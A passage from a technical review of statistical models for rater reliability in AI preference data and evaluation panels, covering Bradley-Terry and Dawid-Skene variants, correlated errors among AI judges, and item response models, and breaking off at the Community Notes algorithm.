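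| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | over 6,400 | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | mean about 19 kept |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | median 67 |
| Infinity-Chat (2025) | 500 | – | 25 | – |

The figures for HH, PRISM and Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes Infinity-Chat.

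With one rater per prompt (L = 1), no number of comparisons per rater (R) reaches Karger and colleagues' threshold, (L − 1)(R − 1)q² = 1. HH raters made almost 1,500 comparisons each, but each prompt has one rater. HH also doesn't break its data down by rater, so outside users can't estimate any rater's accuracy. Community Alignment has many raters on some prompts, but raters write their own prompts after the first turn of a conversation. Since every conversation has at least two turns, at least half of the comparisons have a single rater.

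The largest datasets contain little human judgement. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People verified a small part, and language models used the verified pairs as examples to label more. The final stage, which covered most of the data, involved no human raters.

When several people do judge the same pair, they often disagree. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, above a reference range of 60% to 75%. If all pairs were equally hard and all raters equally accurate, 60% agreement would imply an accuracy of 72%, and 80% would imply 89%. But agreement alone can't show how accurate raters are. Agreement of 75% could come from raters who are right 85% of the time on every pair, or from raters who always pick the better answer on half the pairs and choose at random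 on the other half, where the answers are equally good.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They calculated it after keeping only the three ratings of each pair of responses that agreed best and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. If five people choose between two options by tossing coins, at least three will always agree, so this selection raises agreement however careless the raters are. Estimates of rater accuracy based on the remaining ratings would therefore be too high.

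### Scores in place of item difficulties

The usual model for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance of preferring A to B is σ(r_A − r_B). To let raters differ, we can multiply the difference by a precision η for each rater:

P(rater j prefers A) = σ(ηⱼ × (r_A − r_B)).

When two answers' scores differ by 3, a rater with precision 1 picks the better answer 95% of the time, and one with precision 0.3 does so 71% of the time. A rater with precision 0 guesses, and one with negative precision tends to pick the worse answer.

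The size of the score difference between two answers determines how difficult the pair is to judge. Rater j picks the better answer with probability σ(ηⱼ × |r_A − r_B|), which is GLAD's formula with the rater's precision ηⱼ as ability and the score gap as ease. But GLAD estimates each item's ease separately, while the Bradley-Terry model computes the gaps from the scores. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, so GLAD would need 4,950 ease parameters. The Bradley-Terry model needs only 99 free scores, since adding a constant to all the scores leaves the gaps unchanged, and those scores also determine which answer in each pair is better.

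This saving depends on one scale of quality explaining every choice. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that such cycles occur when different qualities matter in different comparisons, for instance when one pair differs in accuracy and another in tone.

In most preference data, each prompt comes with new answers, so fitting a separate score for each answer would mean estimating two scores from one rating. A reward model avoids this by using a single set of weights to compute scores from the text. A rating of two answers about a Python bug then changes the predicted scores of other answers about Python bugs, including ones that a different rater judged.

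### Crowd-BT

The idea of estimating scores and rater reliability together goes back to Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues published in 2013. According to Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, its formula is

P(rater j prefers A) = βⱼ × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − βⱼ) × σ(r_B − r_A).

In Crowd-BT, rater j reports an ordinary Bradley-Terry choice with probability βⱼ and the opposite choice otherwise, so a rater with βⱼ = 0.5 is guessing. Crowd-BT alternates between updating the scores and the reliabilities, and it needs gold comparisons to set the starting reliabilities. Shejole and colleagues instead use the precision formula, with an EM algorithm that needs no gold data.

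The two formulas describe different kinds of bad rater, as the chance of picking the better answer shows:

| Score gap | Crowd-BT with β = 0.8 | Precision of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 56% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 80% | 92% |

The Crowd-BT rater reverses one choice in five, even when the answer is obvious, while the low-precision rater misses small differences but usually notices large ones. The two raters are almost impossible to tell apart on close pairs, so an analyst needs some pairs with an obvious winner to choose between the formulas.

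### Measuring a rater from singly rated pairs

When only one rater has judged each pair, the ratings alone can't distinguish an expert from a guesser. A reward model that reads the answers makes this possible by acting as a second rater on every pair. Suppose it picks the better answer 80% of the time on pairs it wasn't trained on, and its mistakes are unrelated to the rater's. A rater who is also right 80% of the time will agree with it on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, a rater who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62%, and a guesser will agree on 50%.

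The number of comparisons still limits the estimate. With 19 comparisons, the PRISM median, the standard error of the 80% rater's agreement is 11 percentage points, so even the 18-point gap between that rater and a guesser is less than two standard errors. With 67 comparisons, the Community Alignment median, the standard error falls to 6 points. Guessers are then fairly easy to identify, but the 6-point gap between raters at 80% and 70% is only about one standard error. At HH's mean of 1,473 comparisons, that gap would be easy to detect if the rater identities were public.

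A more accurate reward model also helps. If it were right on 90% of pairs, the gap between the 80% rater and the guesser would widen from 18 points to 24.

### What the comparisons leave open

As in GLAD, the scale isn't fixed, because only the product of precision and score gap matters. To fix it, Shejole and colleagues centre the scores on zero after each round of EM, rescale them to a typical size of one, and adjust the precisions to match. They also use a prior to keep the precisions from becoming extreme.

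As with yes-or-no items, the sign of the scores isn't fixed either, and a language model trained on reversed scores would learn to write worse answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulated control tasks, where each expert judges a private set of pairs. Its method starts with every reward at zero and lets the larger group of experts determine the sign. In simulations with a reliable majority, it found the right sign about 99% of the time.

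Fixing the scale once isn't enough when different raters see different kinds of pairs. If one group judges only code and another only translations, an analyst can double every score gap for code and halve the precision of every code rater without changing any probability. HelpSteer3-Preference contains a similar case. One company supplied the raters for general, science and code prompts, and another for multilingual prompts. The multilingual raters more often called one answer only "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Deciding between these explanations would require some raters from each company to judge the same pairs.

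*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that preference data can't determine the score gap between two answers if attention varies from pair to pair and people also have default leanings towards some answers. For example, a 73% preference for A could come from a score gap of 1 with full attention, a gap of 2 with half attention, or no gap and a leaning towards A. More comparisons, a prior or a larger reward model can't determine which explanation is right. Giving each rater one precision for all pairs rules out most of these alternatives, but only by assuming that a rater's attention is constant.

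A flexible reward model can also fit the raters' errors. When each pair has one rating, a large network can memorise the ratings and make every rater look accurate. If it fits 95% of its training labels, it will agree with a rater who guesses on about 95% of the pairs that rater labelled. The analyst should therefore measure each rater's accuracy on pairs left out of training, for example by hiding a fifth of the ratings at a time, as Paun and colleagues did.

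Holding pairs out doesn't remove errors that many raters share. If most raters favour longer answers regardless of content, the reward model will learn to score them higher. Raters who care most about length will then get the highest estimated precision, and EM will give them more weight in the next round.

### Methods that estimate rater reliability during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, put a Crowd-BT noise model inside DPO and similar training methods. Let p be the current model's probability that the chosen answer really is better, and η the rater's reliability, which here is the chance that their label is right. The probability that this particular label is right is then

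w = pη/(pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

With η = 0.9, a label has a 69% chance of being right if p is 20%, and a 32% chance if p is 5%. The next training step gives weight w to the rater's choice and 1 − w to the opposite one, so labels that look very unlikely push the model in the reverse direction. The method then sets each rater's reliability to the average w of their labels, though in practice it updates this gradually from small batches.

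The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares the trained model's answers with a reference model's.

| Training data | Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts | DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | One reliability shared by all labels | 35.5 | 44.1 |
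| MultiPref | DPO | 28.8 | 36.7 |
| MultiPref | A separate reliability for each of 227 raters | 31.8 | 41.1 |

The UltraFeedback-based data don't identify raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one rater. This fully pooled version gained 7.0 and 3.3 points over DPO, while the version with separate rater reliabilities on MultiPref gained 3.0 and 4.4. The main experiments don't test a shared reliability on MultiPref, so the gain there may have come entirely from allowing for wrong labels in general rather than from knowing who made them.

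The results also depended on the settings. The Mistral gain was 7.0 points when the reliability started at 0.9, and 2.4 to 2.9 points with other starting values. Cao and colleagues checked the reliability estimates by adding known amounts of noise, and the estimates closely matched the true values. But each simulated rater in that check labelled a whole copy of the dataset.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) fits a Dawid-Skene model before training. Raters can answer A, B or tie, so the model has six free parameters for each rater, with no pooling across raters. Its most probable answers become the training labels, and pairs on which reliable raters agree get more weight. On MultiPref, this raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO from 35.6% with equal-weight vote labels to 38.3%. A Qwen 2.5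 model's win rate rose by 1.1 points, but its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, fell by 1.1. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, the Qwen model gained 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.

Some raters in MultiPref gave very few ratings, although the average of about 184 per rater, or 31 per free parameter, seems sufficient. Huang and colleagues traced the lowest reliability scores mainly to these raters. This is the overfitting one would expect from separate confusion matrices, and a prior would have pulled those scores towards the crowd's average.

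The gains also may not have come from modelling raters individually. The Dawid-Skene model labelled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the equal-weight vote, and Huang and colleagues removed ties before training. Dropping pairs with doubtful labels might have helped by itself. They tested a related explanation by removing the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence, which raised the win rate by only 0.5 points. They didn't test a model with one confusion matrix shared by all raters, which would also have marked many split votes as doubtful.

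Huang and colleagues' other dataset, HelpSteer2, has no rater identities, so they used each rating's position in the list as a substitute. "Rater 1" may therefore be many different people. Training improved on this dataset too in most cases, which suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on measuring real individuals.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider ratings from ordinary chatbot users, who have no reason to be careful. Each user sees one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability ½ + η(μ − ½). The method needs only a count of how often each user picks the stronger model's answer, and it pools users by estimating how attentiveness varies across them.

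As with precision and score gaps, the ratings determine only the product of a user's attentiveness η and μ − ½, where μ is the probability that an attentive user prefers the stronger model. A 60% preference for the stronger model fits a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 or a mostly inattentive one with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and equal for all users, and suggest measuring it by having experts label a few tens of pairs. Under this assumption, a user whose questions suit the weaker model would appear inattentive even if they rated carefully.

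The simulation had 400 users with 50 ratings each, and a reward model supplied the attentive user's ratings. In four tests, training on only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive gave a win rate over the original model one to six points higher than training on everyone. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering did not help, although a filter based on the users' true attentiveness would have raised the win rate by eight points.

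| Study | Ratings | Rater model | Baseline | Tested one rating per pair? | Compared pooled with separate reliabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, UltraFeedback | no rater identities | one shared reliability | DPO, label smoothing | yes | no |
| Cao and colleagues, MultiPref | L = 4, R = 184 | separate reliabilities | DPO | no | no |
| Huang and colleagues, MultiPref | L = 4, R = 184 | separate confusion matrices | equal-weight vote | no | no |
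| Cai and Li | simulated, L = 1, R = 50 | pooled attentiveness | DPO on all ratings | yes | no |
| Hosseini and colleagues | simulated, L can be 1 | separate precisions | equal weights, and filters for doubtful comparisons | yes | no |

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses pooling in a smaller setting. It fits a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model to clinicians' judgements on mental healthcare questions, with parameters for each clinician, to reduce overfitting on individual questions.

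The missing comparison of rater-noise models for language models could be run on MultiPref, which has four ratings per pair. *ResponseRank* draws one of the four at random for each training pair, to imitate ordinary RLHF data. It varies the sample size by adding whole raters, so each included rater keeps all their comparisons. An analyst could use the same design to train reward models on single ratings with equal weights, one shared reliability, pooled reliabilities or separate reliabilities, then test each model against the unused ratings. Each rater would have about 46 comparisons on average.

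### Another rating or a new pair

A project with a fixed budget can buy either a second rating of a pair or a first rating of a new one. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis showed in 2008 that repeated labelling can improve a classifier when raters are noisy, particularly if a new item costs much more than another label. In 2018, Khetan and colleagues used a classifier's predictions to estimate the raters' abilities from single labels. They found that labelling many items once produced a better classifier than labelling fewer items several times.

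A rough calculation also suggests that rating new pairs is better than rating the same pairs again. Suppose raters give 30,000 ratings, each with a 75% chance of being right. They could rate 30,000 pairs once each, or rate 10,000 pairs three times each and take the majority label, which would be right 84% of the time. If errors are random, the number of labels needed to learn a pattern grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the share of correct labels. The single labels are then as useful as about 7,500 perfect ones, and the majority labels as about 4,700. Under this approximation, using three ratings per pair is at most three-quarters as useful as using the same ratings on separate pairs, whatever the raters' accuracy.

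In *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models*, Shimizu and Wakabayashi (2022) simulated the choice between labeling more examples once and labeling fewer examples repeatedly. On three image datasets, one label per image gave the best classifier at every budget and rater accuracy they tried, even when raters were right only 30% of the time. Weighting the votes with a Dawid-Skene model made little difference. The exception was a film review classifier built on a pretrained language model, where repeated labels may still be useful. That case is the closest to a reward model, which also starts from a pretrained language model and may need fewer examples. The simulations compared one label with five or more, so the results don't cover two or three.

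More recent work addresses which pairs to compare. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden scores and repeatedly chose the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain. Their method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley-Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it. The simulation used the same noise for every comparison, so raters didn't differ in quality, and it didn't compare the value of repeating ratings with that of rating new pairs.

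However, choosing uncertain pairs is a poor way to learn about raters. When two answers have equal scores, an expert and a guesser both pick each answer half the time. For a rater with precision 1, a comparison is most informative about precision when the score gap is about 2.4, where the rater picks the better answer 92% of the time. Such a comparison is about 7.5 times as informative as one with a gap of 0.5. A project that wants to estimate reliability should therefore include some fairly easy pairs.

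Repeat ratings are also the only direct way to measure how much people disagree, and they provide better labels for testing a reward model. A reasonable compromise is to use most of the budget for single ratings and a small part for shared pairs. With 100 raters and 30,000 ratings, a project could have three people judge each of 1,000 pairs and use the other 27,000 ratings on new pairs. Each rater would then give 30 ratings on shared pairs, as in the earlier example. Those ratings could reveal a crowd with many guessers but could not rank raters of similar accuracy.

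### Disagreement that isn't error

Like the earlier noise models, these reliability models treat a consistent minority as inaccurate, which can greatly reduce its weight. Suppose 80% of pairs have an answer that is better by any standard, and raters choose it 90% of the time. For the other 20%, the better answer depends on whether advice should be blunt or gentle. A majority of raters prefer blunt advice, a minority prefer gentle advice, and both groups choose the answer they prefer 90% of the time. Measured against the majority's answers, the majority are 90% accurate and the minority are 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% accurate.

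The reliability model gives majority raters a log-odds weight of 2.20 and minority raters 1.05. With equal weights, the majority would outvote the minority on questions of tone, but the minority's votes would count fully on everything else. The reliability model also cuts the minority's influence by about half on whether a program runs or a date is correct, although they judge those pairs as well as the majority does.

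Estimating a single truth can still make sense. In many pairs, one response is better, and a developer who releases one model to everyone has to choose some default behaviour. Estimating one set of scores also takes far less data than estimating many. And some apparent differences in values may not reflect stable opinions.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a rating can come from someone who has no real preference, makes one up on the spot, or reads the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In two datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

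Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that was skewed in particular directions, whereas random carelessness would mostly add noise to the results. Filtering raters can therefore change which values the data represent, so developers should compare the labels before and after filtering.

Asking the same rater about the same pair twice, some time apart, helps separate noise from stable disagreement. A rater who guesses will repeat their choice about half the time. A rater who picks the gentler answer 90% of the time will repeat their choice 82% of the time, no matter how rarely other raters agree with them. But as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, repeating questions won't identify raters who read the instructions differently, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent.

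### Modelling groups and individuals

If people's preferences differ in stable ways, averaging them can produce a reward model that suits nobody. A model can instead learn separate rewards for groups or individuals, or predict what share of people would prefer each answer. Either approach needs much more data than estimating one precision per rater.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences in a population, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. For example, if half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Knowing who made each choice helps, because in the divided population the people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C, but seeing this pattern requires several related comparisons from each person.

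Predicting the share of raters who prefer each answer requires many labels per comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains rewards on these shares and had to discard most comparisons from one dataset because they had only one label each. If a population is evenly split, the standard error of the observed share is 29 percentage points with three raters and 10 with 25, the number of raters per pair in Infinity-Chat.

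Learning a group's preferences requires many comparisons from that group. *PLURAL* (2026) judged PRISM too small to train models for particular countries, and its own dataset has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. The answers must also differ in ways the group cares about, because more ratings don't help if both answers in a pair express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used GPT-4o to choose the answers that best matched a given set of values, then fine-tuned models on those choices. The fine-tuned models did little better than chance at expressing those values when the answers were sampled independently, as in most datasets. They won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the same models before fine-tuning when the training data instead had one model write four deliberately different answers.

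A recent result seems to suggest that models of individual raters don't need much data per rater. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of text ratings and measured the error in predicting each rater's held-out ratings, defined as the squared error divided by the squared range of the scale. Within a dataset, raters one standard deviation sparser than average had an error only 0.001 higher (95% interval −0.001 to 0.003). Raters who disagreed with others by one standard deviation more than average had an error 0.025 higher, a significant difference.

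This pattern would also appear if the algorithms learned little about individuals. An algorithm that predicted the crowd's average for everyone would do badly on dissenters, and it would do no better on people who had given more ratings than on people who had given fewer.

The study also provides little evidence about raters who gave very few ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues gave more weight to raters with more held-out ratings, and people who had given only a few ratings seldom had any held out. The researchers compared raters within each dataset, so the result doesn't show what would happen if everyone gave fewer ratings. People who rate a lot may also differ in other ways from those who rate a little, and the datasets contain ratings of single texts instead of choices between two answers. A more direct test of sparsity would keep the same raters, remove some of their training ratings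 at random, and measure how much worse the predictions become.

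## Human and AI judging panels in oversight

People who oversee AI systems often have only a few judgements of each output. Experts check samples of a model's answers, researchers rank competing systems from human ratings, panels of language models judge outputs that people have no time to read, and users of the social network X rate one another's fact-checking notes. The resulting ratings tables have very different shapes. In the table below, the figures for four sets of human ratings come from *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026), those for a panel of AI judges from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), and those for the fact-checking notes from *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026).

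| What the raters judged | Items | Raters | Average L | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical evidence summaries (MSLR) | 39 | 2 | 2 | 39 |
| Factual support for summary sentences (QAGS) | 953 | 169 | 3 | 17 |
| Abuse in chatbot conversations (ConvAbuse) | 2,894 | 8 | 3.3 | 1,196 |
| Answers from six AI systems (MT-Bench) | 960 | 65 | 7 | 103 |
| Language puzzles, with AI judges | 1,000 | 9 | 9 | 1,000 |
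| Community Notes, May to October 2024 | 365,431 | 412,381 | 123 | 109 |

AI judges usually rate every item, so R equals the number of items. Five judges that are each right 70% of the time on 1,000 yes-or-no items exceed Karger and colleagues' threshold about a hundredfold, so there are enough ratings to estimate a weight for each judge accurately. But AI judges make the same mistakes, and nearly all the models in this reference assume independent errors.

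### Two judges that share their mistakes

Suppose judges A and B are each right 70% of the time, and judge C is right 90% of the time. C's errors are independent of the others'. A and B are similar models and agree on 90% of items, but if A's and B's errors were independent, they would agree on only 58%.

The agreement score of A and B is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and each of them has a score of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with C. The triangle calculation then gives

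(A's edge)² = 0.8 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 0.8, and (C's edge)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.128.

The estimated accuracies are 95% for A and B and 68% for C. A Dawid-Skene model fitted to many such items reaches the same estimates. It gives A and B weights of 2.89 each and C 0.75, so A and B, the weaker judges, always outvote C when they agree.

| Votes | Share of items | Model's confidence in its label | Share of labels that are right |
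|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 61% | 99.9% | 96% |
| A and B agree, C dissents | 29% | 99.3% | 22% |
| A and B disagree | 10% | 68% | 90% |

The labels are right 74% of the time, the same as for majority vote, while judge C's labels alone are right 90% of the time. More items wouldn't help, because three judges produce only three pairwise agreement rates, and a model with three accuracies can reproduce them exactly. The model therefore also predicts held-out ratings perfectly well. The problem does show up on gold items, where the correct labels are known. With the true accuracies, the weights are 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, so C outweighs the other two judges combined.

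### How much AI judges overlap

Kohli measured this overlap for nine models from seven developers. The judges answered three sets of questions about how two pieces of text relate, and Kohli scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. On the main set, MNLI, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that they always fail together. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

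effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Five are equivalent to about 2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. Choosing one model from each developer didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous text, because the reference answer is only what most people chose. But the correlation was just as high, at 0.44, on RewardBench, where the correct choices are fixed.

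More accurate judges can share more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as 1.4 independent judges, and they all failed 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five smaller open models averaged 66% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

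The effective number measures how much an average of the judges' votes varies by chance, and it doesn't predict accuracy. Adding the five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

The number matters more when someone uses the votes to compare two systems. If ten judges each rate 100 pairs, someone might run a significance test on all 1,000 votes. Hossain and colleagues did this on many samples of 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench, and also ran a test that counts each pair as one observation. In 28% of the samples, only the test on individual votes found a significant difference. These results show that this test overstated the evidence, not that it picked the wrong winner, because one side consisted of the answers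 that the benchmark marks as better. In the mathematics category, the two tests disagreed in at most 2% of samples.

### Weighting judges whose errors overlap

Kohli also tested whether a better aggregation method could make up for the overlap. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The accuracy-weighted vote uses each judge's accuracy on other items with known answers.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
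|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Dawid-Skene lost to majority vote on MNLI despite having 1,000 ratings from each judge, or about 170 per free parameter. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation with that much data. Kohli attributes the loss to correlated errors, which distort the estimates of the judges' error rates.

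Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, but the accuracy-weighted vote is a weak test of that claim. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. With those accuracies as weights, any five judges outweigh the other four, so the method can break ties but never overturn a majority. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have gained 6.5 points. Identifying that judge requires gold items, but far fewer than labelling the whole dataset. In Li's tests of AI judges, log-odds weights estimated from gold items beat majority vote by about three points, which also supports using gold items to set the weights.

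Another option is to model the overlap between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* adds a parameter for each pair of judges that measures their tendency to vote alike. If this tendency is the same for both true answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with less weight on redundant judges. If it differs, the pattern of agreement also helps identify the true answer. For example, judges might split evenly on harmless outputs but vote as a bloc, in either direction, on harmful ones. A single judge's vote would then be uninformative, but a large panel could identify the harmful outputs from the size of the majority. The method outperformed classical ones on three real tasks with six judges.

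Nine judges form 36 pairs, and 1,000 items are plenty of data to estimate 36 more parameters. A panel of three has too few agreement rates to show that judges A and B overlap, so the analyst needs more judges or gold items.

Hossain and colleagues had less success accounting for correlated errors among judges. They tested two filters for choosing which verdicts to keep. One gave less weight to agreement among judges with correlated errors, and the other ignored support from a group of judges known to share a bias. On eight factuality datasets, neither was more precise than keeping the verdicts with the largest majorities. Each test had only about 150 examples, so it could have missed small gains.

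### Small evaluation sets

An AI panel's R is small when there are few items to judge, as in many studies that check AI judges against human scores. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, addresses this case with an item response model for ratings on a scale. If θᵢ is the quality of item i, judge j gives it a rating of k or higher with probability

σ(aⱼθᵢ − bⱼₖ).

The parameter aⱼ measures how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the thresholds bⱼₖ reflect whether the judge is strict or lenient. On a five-point scale, this model has five parameters per judge, while a confusion matrix has 20 free parameters. A judge who rates 50 items therefore provides ten ratings per parameter instead of 2.5. A prior pulls aⱼ towards zero for judges whose ratings carry little information.

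Ahn drew 30 random panels of five judges and measured the rank correlation between each method's item scores and human scores.

| Dataset | Items | Plain mean | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 50 | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.518 |
| News summaries | 200 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.547 |
| Dialogue responses | 50 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.718 |
| Dialogue responses | 200 | 0.703 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
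| Translations | 50 | 0.442 | 0.423 | 0.442 |
| Translations | 200 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.429 |

Dawid-Skene did worse than the plain mean on all three datasets with 50 items, but with 200 it was slightly better on two and about equal on the third, as one would expect from overfitting. AGORA avoided the loss, but its gain over the plain mean was at most 0.008, so a team that averages its judges' scores loses very little.

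The gain was larger in panels whose members agreed unevenly. Ahn measures this unevenness by calculating each judge's average correlation with the others, then dividing the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Across 60 panels, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.73 with AGORA's gain on the summaries and 0.61 on the dialogues. The ratio requires no human labels, but shared errors can also raise it. In the three-judge example, C is the best judge but agrees least with the others, so weights based on agreement would give C the least influence. The same risk applies to *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which turns reliabilities estimated without labels into log-odds weights for groups of language models.

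### Ranking systems instead of labelling items

An overseer often needs only a ranking of systems, not a label for each output. Choosing the most probable label for each output before ranking the systems can discard useful information. Suppose every answer from system X has a 60% chance of being correct, while system Y's answers have a 95% chance half the time and a 45% chance otherwise. Labelling each answer correct or incorrect, whichever is more probable, gives X a score of 100% and Y a score of 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 60% and 70%, which reverses the ranking and matches the expected share of correct answers.

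Bonagiri and colleagues score systems by averaging in this way. They fit a Dawid-Skene model with priors and give partial credit where an answer can be partly correct. They compare the averages with scores from Dawid-Skene labels and from majority vote.

In their simulations, Dawid-Skene labels gave the most accurate scores at every number of ratings per item. Averaged probabilities had a smaller error than majority vote with five or more ratings. With three, their mean squared error was 0.0057, compared with 0.0048 for majority vote and 0.0036 for Dawid-Skene. Averaged probabilities still ranked the systems slightly closer to the true order than either alternative did. A likely reason is that doubtful items pull every system's score towards the overall average, which distorts the scores more than their order.

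On real data, Bonagiri and colleagues measured stability by randomly dropping some raters and seeing how much each system's rank changed. The table gives the average standard deviation of the ranks, so lower values mean more stable rankings.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene labels | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 65 raters, L = 7 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| MSLR, 2 raters, L = 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

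Averaging helped on MT-Bench, where raters often disagreed, but every method ranked the six systems in the same order when all the raters were included. On MSLR, which had a total of 78 ratings from two raters and four to eight summaries for each of six systems, averaging made the ranks less stable. The other two datasets compare only two systems each, and every method always ranked them the same way.

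A stable method isn't necessarily accurate, since one that ignored the ratings and listed the systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable. These results support averaging probabilities when there are many raters who often disagree, but not when there are two raters and a few dozen items.

### When some systems face harder tests

Sparse data can also make simple averages fail badly. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated AI systems that each take only some of the available tests, with the aim of ranking the systems by ability. The systems take the place of raters in the table, and each test's outcome is known, so there are no latent truths to infer.

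Suppose a system with ability 2 takes only tests of difficulty 1, while a much weaker system, with ability −0.5, takes only tests of difficulty −1.5. In an item response model where all tests have a discrimination of 1, both pass with probability σ(1) = 73%, so their averages are identical. A model with a difficulty parameter can separate them if enough other systems took both sets of tests.

Kang varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulties, and compared each method's ranking with the true one. These are the lowest average rank correlations across the conditions tested:

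| Which results are missing | Simple average | Two-parameter item response model |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the difficulty of the test | 0.24 | 0.993 |
| Random | 0.77 | – |

The simple average did worst with 70% of results missing and the widest range of difficulties. When the same share was missing at random, it still made mistakes because some systems got easier tests by chance, but these mistakes were much less severe. Most of the damage therefore came from which results were missing rather than how many. With no results missing, the simple average ranked the systems almost perfectly.

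An analyst clearly needs the richer model here, since collecting more results in the same biased way would leave the averages just as misleading. But the simulation was also very favourable to that model. Kang generated the data from the model's own two-parameter formula and gave each system 100 attempts at every test it took. Even with 70% of results missing, ten systems and ten tests leave 3,000 outcomes for 30 parameters, or 100 per parameter. The earlier example with three ratings per item had 1.4 ratings per parameter for the same kind of model. An overseer who can choose the tests could avoid the bias more simply by giving every system the same ones.

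### Community Notes

On X, contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. A simple average would let the larger political side decide which notes appear. The existing algorithm instead predicts contributor i's rating of note j as

μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢδⱼ.

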